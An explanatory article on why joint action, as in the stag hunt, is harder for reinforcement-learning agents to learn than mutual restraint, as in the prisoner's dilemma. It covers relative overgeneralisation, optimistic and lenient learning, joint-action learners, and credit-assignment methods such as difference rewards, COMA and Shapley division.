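# Why coordinated joint action is harder to learn than mutual restraint

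## What separates mutual restraint from joint action?

Agents cooperate when they give something up or take a risk to reach an outcome that is better for all of them than if each pursued only its own interest. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Cooperation takes two forms that are easily confused. In mutual restraint, each agent forgoes an act that would benefit it but harm the others, as when fishing crews leave enough fish to breed. In joint action, agents benefit from cooperating only if several of them act together in a matching or complementary way, as when two people lift a load that neither can lift alone. Game theorists, biologists and computer scientists study both forms, mostly through games with two players and two choices.

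Joint action seems harder to learn than mutual restraint because an agent can hold back by itself at any moment, while lifting a load together requires two agents to act at the same time and in the right way. Whether it is actually harder for learning agents depends a good deal on the rewards for each kind of cooperation.

### Two shops and two hunters

Macmillan's *Applications of Game Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of two shoe stores near a campus that each choose between a high markup and a low one. If both choose the same markup, they attract equal numbers of customers. If one store is cheaper, it takes most of the customers and most of the profit, even though it earns less on each sale. Both would do well if both kept prices high, but each does better still by undercutting the other. The stores therefore cooperate by restraint, which means not undercutting each other.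 Only the sellers are cooperating, since their customers pay higher prices as a result, and antitrust law forbids the stores to arrange this openly.

The hunters come from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) turns their story into a game in which each hunter can catch a hare alone. Nobody can bring down a stag alone, but two hunters together have a good chance, and a share of a stag is worth much more than a hare.

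Four payoffs describe either case. R ("reward") is an agent's payoff when both cooperate, and P ("punishment") is its payoff when both defect (decline to cooperate). S ("sucker") is its payoff when it alone cooperates, and T ("temptation") is its payoff when it alone defects. The standard game for restraint is the prisoner's dilemma. In the opening story of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor offers to free either of two prisoners who confesses while the other stays silent. Here is an example with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the agent choosing the row.

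| Example prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is the standard game for joint action, here with payoffs R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −5.

| Example stag hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (stag) | 4, 4 | −5, 3 |
| Defect (hare) | 3, −5 | 1, 1 |

A hare hunter gets 3 if the partner hunts stag but only 1 if both hunt hare, because two hare hunters compete for the same animals. Hunting stag alone gives −5, which is worse than catching nothing, as if the hunter had been injured.

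A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to defecting while its partner still cooperates earns 5 instead of 3. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since an agent that switches alone falls from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium because defecting earns an agent more whatever its partner does, 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects.

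In the stag hunt, by contrast, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to hare while the other hunts stag lowers its own payoff from 4 to 3. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to stag while the other hunts hare lowers its own payoff from 1 to −5.

### Greed and fear

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, separate two motives for defecting, greed and fear. Greed is present when T exceeds R, so exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it. Fear is present when P exceeds S, so an agent that expects its partner to defect does better to defect as well. They define a social dilemma as a game that has at least one of these motives and in which R is larger than each of P, S, and the average of T and S. The last condition rules out games in which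 two agents would do at least as well by taking turns to exploit each other. The example prisoner's dilemma narrowly meets that condition, since R is 3 and the average of T and S is 2.5.

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (2016) uses "greed" for the payoff difference T − R and "fear" for P − S. Neither word refers to a feeling, so both apply equally to a program that stores two numbers and picks the larger. The example prisoner's dilemma has a greed of 2 and a fear of 1. The example stag hunt has no greed, since T − R is −1, but it has a fear of 6.

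To compare games on different scales, Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, divide each difference by the gap between the game's highest and lowest payoffs, a measure they take from Ahn and colleagues. They then sort two-player games into four kinds:

| | No greed | Greed |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | Harmony: cooperating is always best | Coexistence: one agent cooperates, the other defects (the game of chicken) |
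| Fear | Coordination: do what the partner does (the stag hunt) | Defection: defecting is always best (the prisoner's dilemma) |

In *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, a survey of research on learning in such games, Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024) write that the prisoner's dilemma is arguably the hardest of these games because it has both motives. But the number of motives is only a rough guide to difficulty. On the rescaled measure, fear is 0.2 in the example prisoner's dilemma and 0.67 in the example stag hunt. Leibo and colleagues give a much milder stag hunt, with S = 0 instead of −5, in which fear is only 0.25. In the harsher version, an agent must be much more confident that its partner will hunt stag before doing so is the better choice, so a learner that succeeds in one stag hunt may well fail in another.

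### What one agent's cooperation achieves alone

The two games also differ in what a single act of cooperation does for the other agent. Fatima and colleagues describe a simplified prisoner's dilemma called the donation game, in which each agent can give up an amount c to give its partner a larger benefit b. The partner receives b whatever it does. Such benefits are separable because each act of restraint helps the others by itself. In a stag hunt, the benefits are complementary, meaning that the agents gain little or nothing until enough of them act.

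The payoffs show how far a game leans one way or the other. Compare what a partner's cooperation adds to an agent's payoff when the agent defects and when it cooperates:

| Game | Added if the agent defects (T − P) | Added if the agent cooperates (R − S) |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game | b | b |
| Example prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 |
| Example stag hunt | 2 | 9 |

The example prisoner's dilemma is nearly separable. In the stag hunt, a partner's effort is worth 9 to an agent that is also hunting the stag and 2 to one that is not, a difference of 7. Rearranging the four payoffs shows that this difference always equals fear minus greed. So benefits are complementary exactly when fear exceeds greed, at least with two players.

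Larger groups complicate this distinction. In the public goods game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as a many-player prisoner's dilemma, players put goods into a common pot that multiplies them and pays them out in equal shares. If ten players have 10 units each and the pot triples its contents, a player who contributes all 10 units adds 3 to every player's payout, including their own. The benefits are fully separable because each such contribution leaves the giver 7 units worse off and the group as a whole 20 better off, however many others contribute.

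The same entry describes a voting game. Twenty-five people support a proposal, which passes if 13 of them vote, and voting is a small nuisance. One person's vote matters only if exactly 12 others vote. In equilibrium, either nobody votes or exactly 13 people do. A lone voter wastes the effort, as a lone stag hunter does. But a fourteenth voter wastes it too, so supporters are again tempted to leave the work to others, which the two stag hunters were not.

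Trust is also harder to sustain in larger groups. David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people could not, and Skyrms reads this as a claim about stag hunts in which everyone must take part. In such a hunt, if each partner independently turns up with probability 0.9, an agent succeeds 90% of the time with one partner but only about 39% of the time with nine.

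### Why the payoffs decide, and not the posture

Mutual restraint and joint action can't be told apart by whether the agents visibly hold back or act. Rousseau's hunter does his part in a joint action by holding back, staying "faithful to his post" while a hare runs past. In another of the encyclopedia's stories, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Trading requires each to act by handing over a cap, but each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does. The exchange is therefore a prisoner's dilemma and belongs with mutual restraint.

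Keeping prices high is not always a case of mutual restraint either. *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, from CORE Econ's free economics textbook, describes two firms that earn 90 each if both set a high price and 36 each if both set a low one. A firm that undercuts alone earns 72 and leaves its rival with nothing. Since that is 18 less than it would earn by matching its rival's high price, neither firm wants to undercut once both prices are high. The payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S, which makes this a stag hunt. A study reporting that algorithms learned to keep prices high must therefore also report the profits from undercutting to show which kind of cooperation they learned.

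Shared resources often fall between mutual restraint and joint action. The encyclopedia plots the payoff from grazing a common pasture as an S-shaped curve. When nearly everyone grazes, one herder's restraint has no effect. Near the limit of what the pasture can bear, each cow kept away makes a large difference, and below that limit further restraint adds little. So restraint can have a threshold, as a stag hunt does, but a herder never does worse by grazing than by staying away.

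Joint action need not be risky. If S in the example stag hunt rises from −5 to 1, waiting alone for the stag yields as much as competing for hares. The hunters need each other as much as before, but the fear is gone, and hunting stag is never the worse choice.

### Three problems that share the name "coordination"

Drivers can safely keep to the left or the right, as long as everyone does the same. Nobody has a reason to defect, so they only have to settle on a common convention, but agents can fail even at this. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull over to the right) and another on Indian ones (pull over to the left). When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the special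 training. Each model followed a rule that works when all drivers share it, so a more capable model with the same habits could have failed in the same way.

Coordination gets harder when the parties prefer different equilibria. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. The forum post *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* gives a version with two pubs. If Alice and Bob meet at Alice's favourite, Alice gets 20 and Bob gets 10. If they meet at Bob's, the payoffs are reversed. They get 2 each if each goes to their own favourite, and 1 each if each goes to the other's. Either meeting is an equilibrium, and no other outcome would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. But if they hold out for different meetings, they may not meet at all.

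The hunters have no such conflict, because both rank the stag first and there is only one way to get it. But going for the stag works only if both do it, so each needs assurance that the other will, or what Skyrms calls "a measure of trust". Talk helps less here than it does with a convention, where a driver who announces "I keep left" has no reason to lie. In the example stag hunt, a hunter who intends to chase hares gets 3 if the partner goes after the stag and 1 if the partner chases hares too. Hunters therefore have a reason to promise to go after the stag whatever they intend to do.

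An agent that copies its partner's last move may quickly settle on a convention but never risk hunting stag, so experiments on one of these problems are weak evidence about the others. People who say joint action is hard usually mean the trust problem. Sometimes they also mean a convention problem, in which the hunters must agree on which stag to hunt and when.

### How learning agents learn

So far the agents have known the payoffs, but most agents in research on learning start without that knowledge and work by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*). Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent learns by changing this policy to increase its total reward over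 time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Q-learning does this by keeping an estimate, Q, of how much reward will follow from each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, and the last term is the value of the best action available in the next state. In a game that ends after one round, the last term drops out, and the estimate becomes a running average of past rewards that gives more weight to recent ones. Suppose α is 0.1 and an agent in the example prisoner's dilemma values defecting at 2. If it defects against a cooperator and receives 5, the estimate rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. If the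 partner then starts defecting, each further round gives a reward of 1 and the estimate falls towards 1.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions from a table of values. The policy's parameters are often the weights of a neural network. After each batch of experience, the method changes these parameters so that actions with high returns become more probable.

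An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never discover a better one. Exploration means trying other actions to learn their value. Leibo and colleagues used a common method called epsilon-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. They started ε at 1, so that every choice was random, and lowered it to 0.1 during training.

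The simplest way to train several agents at once is to make each an independent learner, which learns from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Leibo and colleagues call this a kind of bounded rationality, because the agents do not reason about one another's learning. As the falling estimate above suggested, the environment keeps changing as the partners learn, so an estimate can be accurate when the agent forms it and wrong soon after. An independent learner in the prisoner's dilemma also never observes the benefit of its restraint, because that benefit appears in its partner's reward.

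Researchers often train agents by self-play, where an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. This gives it an unlimited supply of equally skilled partners. But the copies also share the same habits, so a pair that coordinates well after self-play may have learned a private convention that fails with unfamiliar partners.

### A puzzle for the claim

Classical game theory implies that joint action should be easier to learn than mutual restraint, the opposite of the intuitive ranking. Fatima and colleagues report that, for a single round, it predicts mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and either mutual cooperation or mutual defection in the stag hunt. If agents settle on the predicted outcomes, they should sometimes learn to hunt stag together but never learn restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, unless something outside the single round, such as the prospect of meeting again,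 changes the incentive to defect.

Play can stay at an equilibrium once it gets there, but Fatima and colleagues point out that the theory does not settle which of several equilibria will arise, or how play gets to one. In a stag hunt, two learners can spend their whole training at mutual defection, even though they would reach a better equilibrium if both switched at once. "Harder to learn" therefore covers three questions: whether the agents find cooperation, by trying it together often enough for its rewards to show; whether they choose it, once their estimates reflect how their partners actually behave; and whether it lasts, when each agent goes on learning and could still switch. For the example stag hunt, the equilibrium analysis settles only the third question. Cooperation can last there because a hunter who abandons a working partnership drops from 4 to 3. In the example prisoner's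 dilemma, the same move raises the agent's payoff from 3 to 5, so even two agents that happen to find restraint early have a reason to unlearn it.

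## Why does trial and error undervalue an action that needs a partner?

Two agents that hunt stag together have a reason to continue, but independent learners often never start hunting together. They seldom try their parts in the same round. Each agent often tries alone, which lowers its estimate of what its part is worth.

### How rarely agents try the same thing at once

If each of n agents independently tries its part in a joint action with probability e, all of them try it together with probability eⁿ. At e = 0.1, two agents match one time in 100 and five agents one time in 100,000. A task that takes several matched moves in a row is harder still, since two agents complete three matched moves by chance once in a million attempts.

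The real rate is often lower, because an agent divides its exploration among all its possible actions. Under the epsilon-greedy rule with ε at 0.1, an agent with five actions has a 2% chance per round of picking any given action it doesn't already favour. Two such agents both pick that action in the same round once every 2,500 rounds on average.

An agent can try restraint alone. At e = 0.1, it holds back in one round in ten, and its partner benefits each time. But the agent gets the reward for mutual restraint in only one round in 100, the same rate as for joint action.

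More individual exploration does not always solve the problem. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes a simulated task in which five rovers all had to be at a single target. The rovers failed when they earned a bonus for varying their own experience, but succeeded when a different bonus steered them towards exploring in ways that complemented one another.

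With few agents and few actions, though, chance matches are common. If two agents have three actions each and choose at random, as many learners do at the start of training, they try any given combination one time in nine. Small teams like this find the best joint action early, but they may still learn to avoid it.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied how this happens using a game in which two agents always receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Each agent has three actions. One agent chooses the row of the payoff table and the other chooses the column.

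| Climbing game | Column action 1 | Column action 2 | Column action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row action 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row action 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row action 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents would like to earn 11. But if the column agent chooses at random, the row agent's three actions earn −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 on average. Action 1 looks worst, although it is the only one that can earn 11, and the row agent comes to favour action 3. The column agent does too, because its averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation, which means preferring an action that does fairly well with any partner to one that does best with the right partner.

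Within a few rounds, an agent can begin to undervalue an action that needs a partner. A row agent with a learning rate of 0.1 might initially value action 1 at 0. If both agents play action 1, its estimate rises to 1.1. If it plays action 1 again but its partner plays action 2, the reward of −30 lowers the estimate to 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.1 × 30, or about −2. The agent then chooses action 1 less often, which gives its partner fewer chances to be rewarded for that action.

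Both agents soon settle on action 3 and earn 5, but *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains why they later switch in this kind of game. While the column agent keeps choosing action 3, the row agent discovers by exploring that action 2 earns 6, and switches. The column agent then discovers that action 2 earns 7, and switches too. Now neither can do better alone, because if only one agent tries action 1, both get −30. Claus and Boutilier observed payoffs rise from 5 to 6 to 7 and no further.

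By then action 1 looks even worse than it did at the start. If the column agent plays action 2 but chooses at random 10% of the time, the row agent's action 1 averages −27.6 and its action 2 averages 5.7. Action 1 would become the better choice only if the column agent switched from action 2 to action 1 in nearly half of all rounds. Claus and Boutilier prove that learners whose exploration fades gradually will reach an equilibrium, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will be the best one. Fading exploration also makes each later switch slower.

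Learners are more likely to avoid the best joint action when the penalty for a mismatch is larger. In the penalty game, from the same paper, two agents each receive 10 if both play action 1 or both play action 3, and 2 if both play action 2. If one plays action 1 and the other plays action 3, each receives a negative reward k. Every other combination gives them 0. Against a random partner, actions 1 and 3 average (10 + k)/3 and action 2 averages 2/3, so actions 1 and 3 look worse than action 2 once the penalty is larger than 8. Over 100 runs at each setting, learners became less likely to reach 10 as the penalty grew. At a penalty of 100, they were almost certain to settle for 2.

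An action that needs a partner can also look worse when a partner choosing at random has more alternatives. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a game with actions A, B and C in which two agents earn 3 if both play A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. A is the better choice only if the partner plays it at least two-fifths of the time. A random partner plays A only a third of the time, so the learner moves away from A. Without C, the same partner would play A half the time, and A would look best from the beginning.

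### The same low estimate in a prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation looks bad to an exploring learner in restraint games as well as in joint-action games. Against a partner who acts at random, cooperating averages 1.5 and defecting averages 3 in the example prisoner's dilemma, while stag averages −0.5 and hare averages 2 in the example stag hunt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner ranks its actions correctly, and no change in the partner's behaviour would reverse that ranking. In the climbing game, the row agent's estimate of −6.3 for action 1 is also an accurate average of the rewards it has received, but that average depends on the partner still choosing at random. If the partner always played action 1, the row agent would earn 11 from action 1, −30 from action 2 and 0 from action 3.

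Trial and error undervalues joint action in a way that it doesn't undervalue one-shot restraint. A learner that avoids action 1 is choosing reasonably given what its partner does, and so is the partner, but both would earn more if they changed together. Anything that stops each learner's avoidance from reinforcing the other's can help them. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a learner more whatever its partner does, so better information only gives it stronger reason to defect.

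### Discounting early failures

One remedy is to give less weight to bad results, since the partner may have caused them. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a survey of multi-agent learning, notes that an agent can take the best action and still receive a low reward because the others are exploring. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, therefore uses a larger learning rate, α, when a result is better than the current estimate and a smaller one, β, when it is worse.

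The ratio between the two rates determines how optimistic the learner is. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the two extremes. If β equals α, the method is ordinary Q-learning. As β approaches 0 and α approaches 1, it becomes distributed Q-learning, an older method that never lowers an estimate and so keeps only the best result of each action.

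The effect is easy to calculate when the partner chooses at random. The table compares the plain averages with the values that a hysteretic learner's estimates settle around when α is ten times β.

| Game and actions | Plain average | Hysteretic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing game, row actions 1, 2, 3 | −6.3, −5.7, 1.7 | 6.7, 4.8, 4.2 |
| Example stag hunt: stag, hare | −0.5, 2.0 | 3.2, 2.8 |
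| Example prisoner's dilemma: cooperate, defect | 1.5, 3.0 | 2.7, 4.6 |

Optimism makes the joint action rank highest in both coordination games. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection still ranks highest, because its best result (T = 5) is better than the best result of cooperating (R = 3). A method that helps agents learn joint action can therefore fail to help them learn restraint.

Even where optimistic learning works, its rates need tuning. When α is only twice β, the row agent's estimates in the climbing game settle around −1.6, −0.8 and 2.5, so it again prefers action 3. An optimistic learner also overvalues actions whose rewards depend on chance. If an action yields 10 or −10 on a coin toss, its average value is 0, but when α is ten times β the learner values it at about 8 and would choose it over a certain 5.

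Lenient learning deals with luck by making the optimism temporary. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent that at first ignores many low rewards, then ignores fewer each time it returns to the same situation and action. It ends up averaging its rewards in the usual way where it has plenty of experience, while staying optimistic about what it has rarely tried. In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) designed a version for games with random rewards and compared it with other algorithms for independent learners. Their version was in the top rank more often than any of the others and usually needed at most one parameter tuned.

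Both methods need at least one success to learn from. If five agents match once in 100,000 rounds, an optimistic learner may finish training without a good result to remember, and a lenient one may stop being lenient before the first match.

### Learning what each combination pays

An agent that can see its partner's actions can keep a separate estimate for each combination of their actions. Claus and Boutilier call such an agent a joint-action learner. In the climbing game, its table has nine entries, one of which will record the 11 that action 1 earns when both agents play it. An independent learner has only one estimate for action 1, which mixes that 11 with the −30 and the 0.

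In their first test, two agents earned 10 for matching on either of two actions and nothing for a mismatch. Over 100 runs, the joint-action learners did only slightly better than the independent ones despite their extra knowledge, because each agent still had to choose its own action. It did so by averaging the values in its table over what it expected its partner to do. In the climbing game, a joint-action learner that expects a random partner therefore values action 1 at −6.3, the same as before.

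Knowing the combinations therefore helps only if the agent also chooses differently. Claus and Boutilier tried three other rules in the penalty game with a penalty of 10:

- Agents that rated each action by its best entry did poorly, because actions 1 and 3 both have an entry of 10 and the agents could not settle on the same one.
- Agents that weighted the best entry by the probability of the partner doing its part reached 10 in every run.
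- Agents that gave equal weight to the best entry and the ordinary average also always reached 10, and earned more along the way.

The first rule fails for a general reason. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that a game with a shared reward is a single decision problem if a central planner picks everyone's actions, but not if the agents choose separately, because knowing the highest possible reward doesn't tell them which of several equally good combinations the others will choose.

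The number of joint values to learn also grows quickly with the number of agents. Two agents with five actions each have 25 combinations, and ten such agents have almost 9.8 million. In *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a neural network that estimated the value of each combination separately failed to learn the values of a many-agent climbing game in the available training time. More combinations also mean more chances for an estimate to be too high by luck, and a learner that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick one of these. In *QSIM*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on the resulting error. The bound grows with the square root of the number of agents, so it doubles from four agents to sixteen.

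A common simplification is to build the team's value from one value per agent. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this limits what the estimates can represent. In the climbing game, for example, if the team's value has to be a simple sum of one number for each agent's action, the closest overall fit to the nine rewards puts the best combination at −9.2 instead of 11, and the combination with a reward of 5 at 8.8.

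### When central learning did not help

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) tested joint values in a chase that lasts many moves. Two predators hunted two prey on a 5×5 or 8×8 grid, under six combinations of speed and stamina. The agents trained for 200,000 episodes, with ten runs per condition. Each independent learner kept values for its own five actions. Under central learning, each team kept one table of values for its 25 joint actions, and each member chose its action by averaging those values over its teammate's possible actions.

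Central learning made both predators and prey perform worse, significantly so in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large one. Its predators took up to 18 steps longer to capture prey. When both teams used the same method on the small grid at equal speed, captures took 7.6 steps longer with central learning. About 3.3 of those steps came from sharing the reward, which makes it harder to tell which agent earned it, and 4.3 from the joint table.

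Atif and Atif then had both predators carry out the best joint action in the table instead of averaging. On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, the mean capture time fell 42%, from 40.8 steps to 23.7. In the other small-grid settings the change helped little or not at all, and on the large grid it made the predators 6 to 15% slower in every setting.

Lack of experience probably explains the difference. The values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so combinations that the predators had never tried looked best. In 14 to 27% of visits on the small grid, the joint action with the highest estimated value was one they had never tried, compared with 80 to 94% on the large grid. So the remedy for undervaluing joint action still suffers from the first problem, that agents seldom try it.

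But this test did not require joint action, since one predator could catch prey alone. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take the non-cooperative option whenever it is available. The predators were often together at a capture, but this may not have been teamwork, since they mostly approached from the same side, as they would if each simply chased the nearest prey. Atif and Atif built a version in which a capture takes two predators but did not run it, so central learning may still be more useful where agents need each other.

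### Choosing the samples together

Even when joint action is better on average, a small sample can make it look worse. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, illustrate this with a mild stag hunt in which R = 12, T = 6, P = 2 and S = 0. Against a random partner, cooperating averages 6 and defecting averages 4, so both agents should learn to cooperate. But if they play four rounds and each happens to cooperate exactly when the other defects, each gets 0 whenever it cooperates and 6 whenever it defects, so both learn to defect. If both choose at random, the chance that all four rounds are mismatched in this way is 1 in 16.

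Each agent in the example may have cooperated in two of the four rounds, so neither could find anything wrong with its own data. Having each agent correct its own sampling can even make things worse. If one has just cooperated and the other has just defected, each will switch to the action it has used less, and they will keep switching without ever cooperating in the same round.

Corrado and Hanna let a central program choose both agents' actions during training, favouring combinations that had come up too rarely. The agents still learned separate policies and acted alone afterwards. The researchers tested this on three grid tasks, including one in which two agents have to push a boulder together and are penalised if only one tries. Over 100 runs per task, central sampling raised the success rate by 15 percentage points in a small grid world, 19 in the boulder task and 10 in a foraging task.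 Correcting each agent's sampling separately helped marginally in foraging, did not help in the boulder task, and lowered the success rate by 20 points in the grid world.

These gains don't show that better sampling fixes relative overgeneralisation. In most of the games, the average update at the start of training pointed away from the best joint action, so Corrado and Hanna rescaled the rewards in some of them to make it point towards that action. Without that change, a more representative sample would only have given the agents a more accurate estimate of an update that pointed the wrong way. The method also needs a central policy over all combinations of the agents' actions, which becomes hard to learn with many agents.

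The same experiments included all 21 structurally distinct two-by-two games in which the agents agree on the best outcome. In 18 of them, ordinary independent sampling reached that outcome in at least 95% of runs, which is a reason not to exaggerate the difficulty.

### Sharing information before acting

A different approach lets agents exchange information just before they choose. In *Action-Graph Policies*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents a private random number. The team earned 1 if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers acted, and lost 1 otherwise. An agent that sees only its own number can do little better than to act when that number is above two-thirds. If all six follow that rule, exactly two of them act 32.9% of the time. Existing methods succeeded in 23 to 45% of trials, and action-graph policies in 95.7%. In a second version, which added a penalty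 when two agents with similar numbers both acted, action-graph policies still succeeded about 96% of the time, while the other methods' success rates dropped sharply.

The method builds a network with a node for each action available to each agent. Each node combines the action with what that agent has observed, and the nodes exchange messages before any agent chooses. When Gupta and colleagues cut the links between different agents, success fell to about the level of the independent methods. Since the messages can carry information about the private numbers, this result suggests that communication helps, but it doesn't show that agents can learn the task without it.

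The paper also overstates the limits of agents that don't exchange messages. In its example, exactly two of five drones must climb, and it gives 34.6% as the best possible success rate for drones acting independently. That limit holds only if all five climb with the same probability. If two always climb and the other three never do, they succeed every time. Fixed roles fail in the paper's experiment, though, because the right pair changes from round to round.

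Language models can avoid much of the trial and error by reading a description of the game and the partner's policy. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini write each agent's policy as a program, given the partner's program. In the climbing game the pair earned 11 each from the start, and in the penalty game they reached the best outcome after one update. The model could see what the partner would do, so it never had to judge action 1 by its average payoff against a random partner. It did much worse in a foraging task in which two agents had to reach food and load it at the same moment. Results varied widely between attempts, and average performance fell late in training.

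## How does an agent learn which of its actions paid off?

When two agents load the food together, both receive a reward, but the reward doesn't show which of their moves earned it. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions, and by which agent, produced a reward.

A lone agent only has to assign credit across time. If it walks ten steps to food, it has to learn that the walk was worthwhile. In Q-learning, a high estimate for the last step raises the estimate for the step before it, and so on back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that is ten steps ahead counts for about 3.5.

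Agents in a team must also assign credit among themselves. Du and colleagues point out that a single shared reward doesn't distinguish a helpful agent from an unhelpful one. If one robot fetches everything while another wanders about, both receive the same reward, and the second may never learn to do anything else. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem.

### How teammates hide a contribution

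Suppose each of n agents works in a random half of all rounds, and the team earns 1 for every agent that works. Every agent receives the whole team reward, so its reward also depends on its teammates' choices. Each teammate adds 1/4 to the variance of that reward, so together they add (n − 1)/4. An agent needs about 4(n − 1) rounds to estimate the effect of its own work to within a standard error of one half.

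| Team size | Effect of one agent's work | Standard deviation due to teammates | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 17 | 1 | 2 | 64 |
| 101 | 1 | 5 | 400 |

*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. The extra variance that teammates add to an agent's policy-gradient update can grow in proportion to their number. It also grows with the square of how much their actions matter, so doubling the value of each teammate's work would quadruple the variance in the example.

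When a joint action needs every agent, one agent's contribution is hard to detect for a different reason. If five agents must all lift and each lifts half the time, one agent's choice affects the outcome only when the other four lift, which happens in one round in 16 on average. In the other rounds, the agent gets the same reward whether it lifts or not.

### Comparing the result with what would have happened

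A difference reward isolates an agent's own effect by subtracting from the team's reward what the team would have earned if this agent had done something else and everyone else had acted as before. If 50 teammates worked and the agent did too, its difference reward is 51 − 50 = 1. If 60 teammates worked, it is still 61 − 60 = 1, so the teammates' choices add no noise.

Suppose lifting a load earns the team 10 and takes two people. If two people lift it, each gets a credit of 10, because the team would have earned 0 without either one. The credits add up to 20, twice what the team earned, but this causes no trouble in training because they only steer learning and don't have to match the team's earnings. If a third person helps with the same load, all three get 0, because the team would still have succeeded without any one of them. Someone who lifts alone also gets 0, and learns nothing about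 how close the lift was to succeeding.

Counterfactual baselines use an average instead of one fixed alternative. The best-known method is COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Du and colleagues describe. It estimates the value of what all the agents did, then subtracts the average value of the actions this agent might have taken, weighted by how likely its current policy is to choose each one. If the partner lifts and the agent lifts half the time, the baseline is 5, so lifting gets a credit of +5 (10 − 5) and staying idle gets −5 (0 − 5).

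Shapley division, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, splits exactly what the team earned among its agents. Each agent's share is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every possible order of joining. In the two-person lift, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 10, so each gets 5.

| Credit per person after a successful lift worth 10 | Two lift, two needed | Three lift, two needed |
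|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 10 | 10 |
| Difference reward | 10 | 0 |
| Counterfactual baseline, if each lifts half the time | 5 | 0 |
| Shapley division | 5 | 3.3 |

All these methods need information that an independent learner lacks. A difference reward requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which a simulator can supply but the real world usually can't. COMA requires access to every agent's actions during training, and it has to learn the value of their combinations. Shapley division requires the reward that every possible subset of the team would have earned, and a team of 20 agents has more than a million subsets.

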